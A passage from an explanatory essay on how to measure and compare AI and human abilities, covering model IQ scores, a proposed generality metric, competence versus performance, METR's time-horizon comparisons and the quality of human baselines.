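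A model's IQ score is also hard to interpret. An IQ ranks a person among others her age, but a model has no age group, and it may have seen the questions, or many like them, during training. If a company announces that its model has an IQ of 130, that means the model answered about as many questions correctly as a person with that score would. Such a person would probably do fairly well at university, but we have no evidence for a similar inference about the model.

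Hendrycks and his colleagues reduce this problem by testing many narrow abilities separately, so that a model can't make up for a bad memory with a large vocabulary. They still have to assume that a test that measures memory in people also measures it in a machine. This seems reasonable when the task is close to the ability, as when a tester tells a model a story and asks about it a week later. It is more doubtful for reaction time, which psychologists measure partly because of what it may indicate about a person's brain.

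### Measuring generality instead

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that testers usually rely on three assumptions: that a good system should do well at many tasks, that some fixed list of tasks represents intelligence, and that a real property called intelligence explains the results. They would keep only the first and stop treating scores as a measure of intelligence. As evidence, they show that models with higher ARC-AGI scores are not always the ones people prefer to use, or the ones that do best at practical tasks such as picking out names in a text.

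Dhar and colleagues illustrate this with three engineers, each designing a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One tries to improve its average performance in all three sports. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and builds a robot that can't play polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and fails, because the sports make conflicting demands. The example shows that someone can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden ability. It doesn't rule out such an ability, because they stipulate that the third engineer fails, and people who are good at one sport are often quite good at others.

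Their basic measure is a system's average performance over all the tasks it might meet, weighted by how likely each task is. It resembles Legg and Hutter's score, which derives its weights from the lengths of programs, but here someone who knows how people will use the system chooses the weights. That makes the measure more practical, though the ranking still depends on the weights.

An average doesn't show which tasks a system fails. Suppose there are tasks at four levels of difficulty. One system solves everything at levels 1 and 2 and nothing harder. Another solves everything at levels 1 and 4 but nothing in between. Both average 50%, yet most of us would find the first much easier to trust. Dhar and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the reciprocal of the spread of a system's successes across difficulty levels. By their formula, with sums in place of integrals, the first system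 scores 1.41 and the second 0.47.

But a third system that solves everything at all four levels scores 0.45, lower than either of the others, because its many successes are spread out. The formula can help us choose between systems, but it makes sense only when their abilities are similar. Anyone who uses it has to report ability separately, so it doesn't give us a single number for how general a system is.

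Replacing "intelligence" with "generality" therefore makes the hard choices more visible, though it doesn't remove them. If a company says its model succeeds at 70% of the tasks on a published list, a buyer can cross out the tasks she doesn't need.

### What a fair comparison needs

Someone who speaks excellent French may do badly in a telephone interview if the line is poor. Linguists distinguish what a speaker knows (competence) from how she does on a particular occasion (performance). In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers who compare people with machines often neglect this distinction. Both people and machines may fail a test because they lack an ability or because something about the test prevents them from showing it.

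Some strange mistakes by image-recognition programs illustrate his point. A program may label a meaningless pattern as a familiar object, which no person would do, but many of these programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "a meaningless pattern". In 2019 Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone showed people such pictures and asked them to guess which label a machine had chosen. People usually guessed correctly when they had only a few labels to choose from. Part of the apparent difference between people and machines came from the answers each was allowed to give.

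Tests can also unfairly favour machines, for example when a model has trained on thousands of similar questions and the people are seeing one for the first time. Access to a laptop also changes what a person can do, as the factoring examples showed. At a minimum, both sides need the same instructions, tools and opportunity to practise, and a reason to try hard. METR's method meets part of this standard because it gives engineers and models the same instructions and scores their work with the same program.

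Whether people or machines score higher can depend on how much time both are given. In 2024 METR gave AI agents and human experts the same research problems in machine learning. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Either the two-hour or the 32-hour result alone would have misled readers about how the two compared. Current models would presumably do much better.

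Researchers also need to say which people they mean. Aguilera Briones notes that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort they are allowed. Witkin objects that METR took its times from a small and biased sample of people. In METR's original study, contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long to do some of METR's own programming work as the people who regularly maintained the code. If the same were true of all METR's tasks, GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes would be between 12 and 43 minutes of a maintainer's time. GPT-5's horizon would still be 61 times as long as GPT-4's, because both would shrink by the same factor, but the models would compare far less favorably with a person who knew the code.

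In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines, the human results that models are compared with. They concluded that researchers often don't collect or describe these results carefully enough to support claims that a model is "superhuman". They published a checklist that covers, among other things, who took part and how the researchers recruited them.

The right conditions also depend on the purpose of the comparison. A hospital considering a program to read X-rays should compare it with its own radiologists while they have access to the patient's notes and can ask a colleague. A psychologist who wants to know whether the program detects the same things in an X-ray as a radiologist does should give both only the image.
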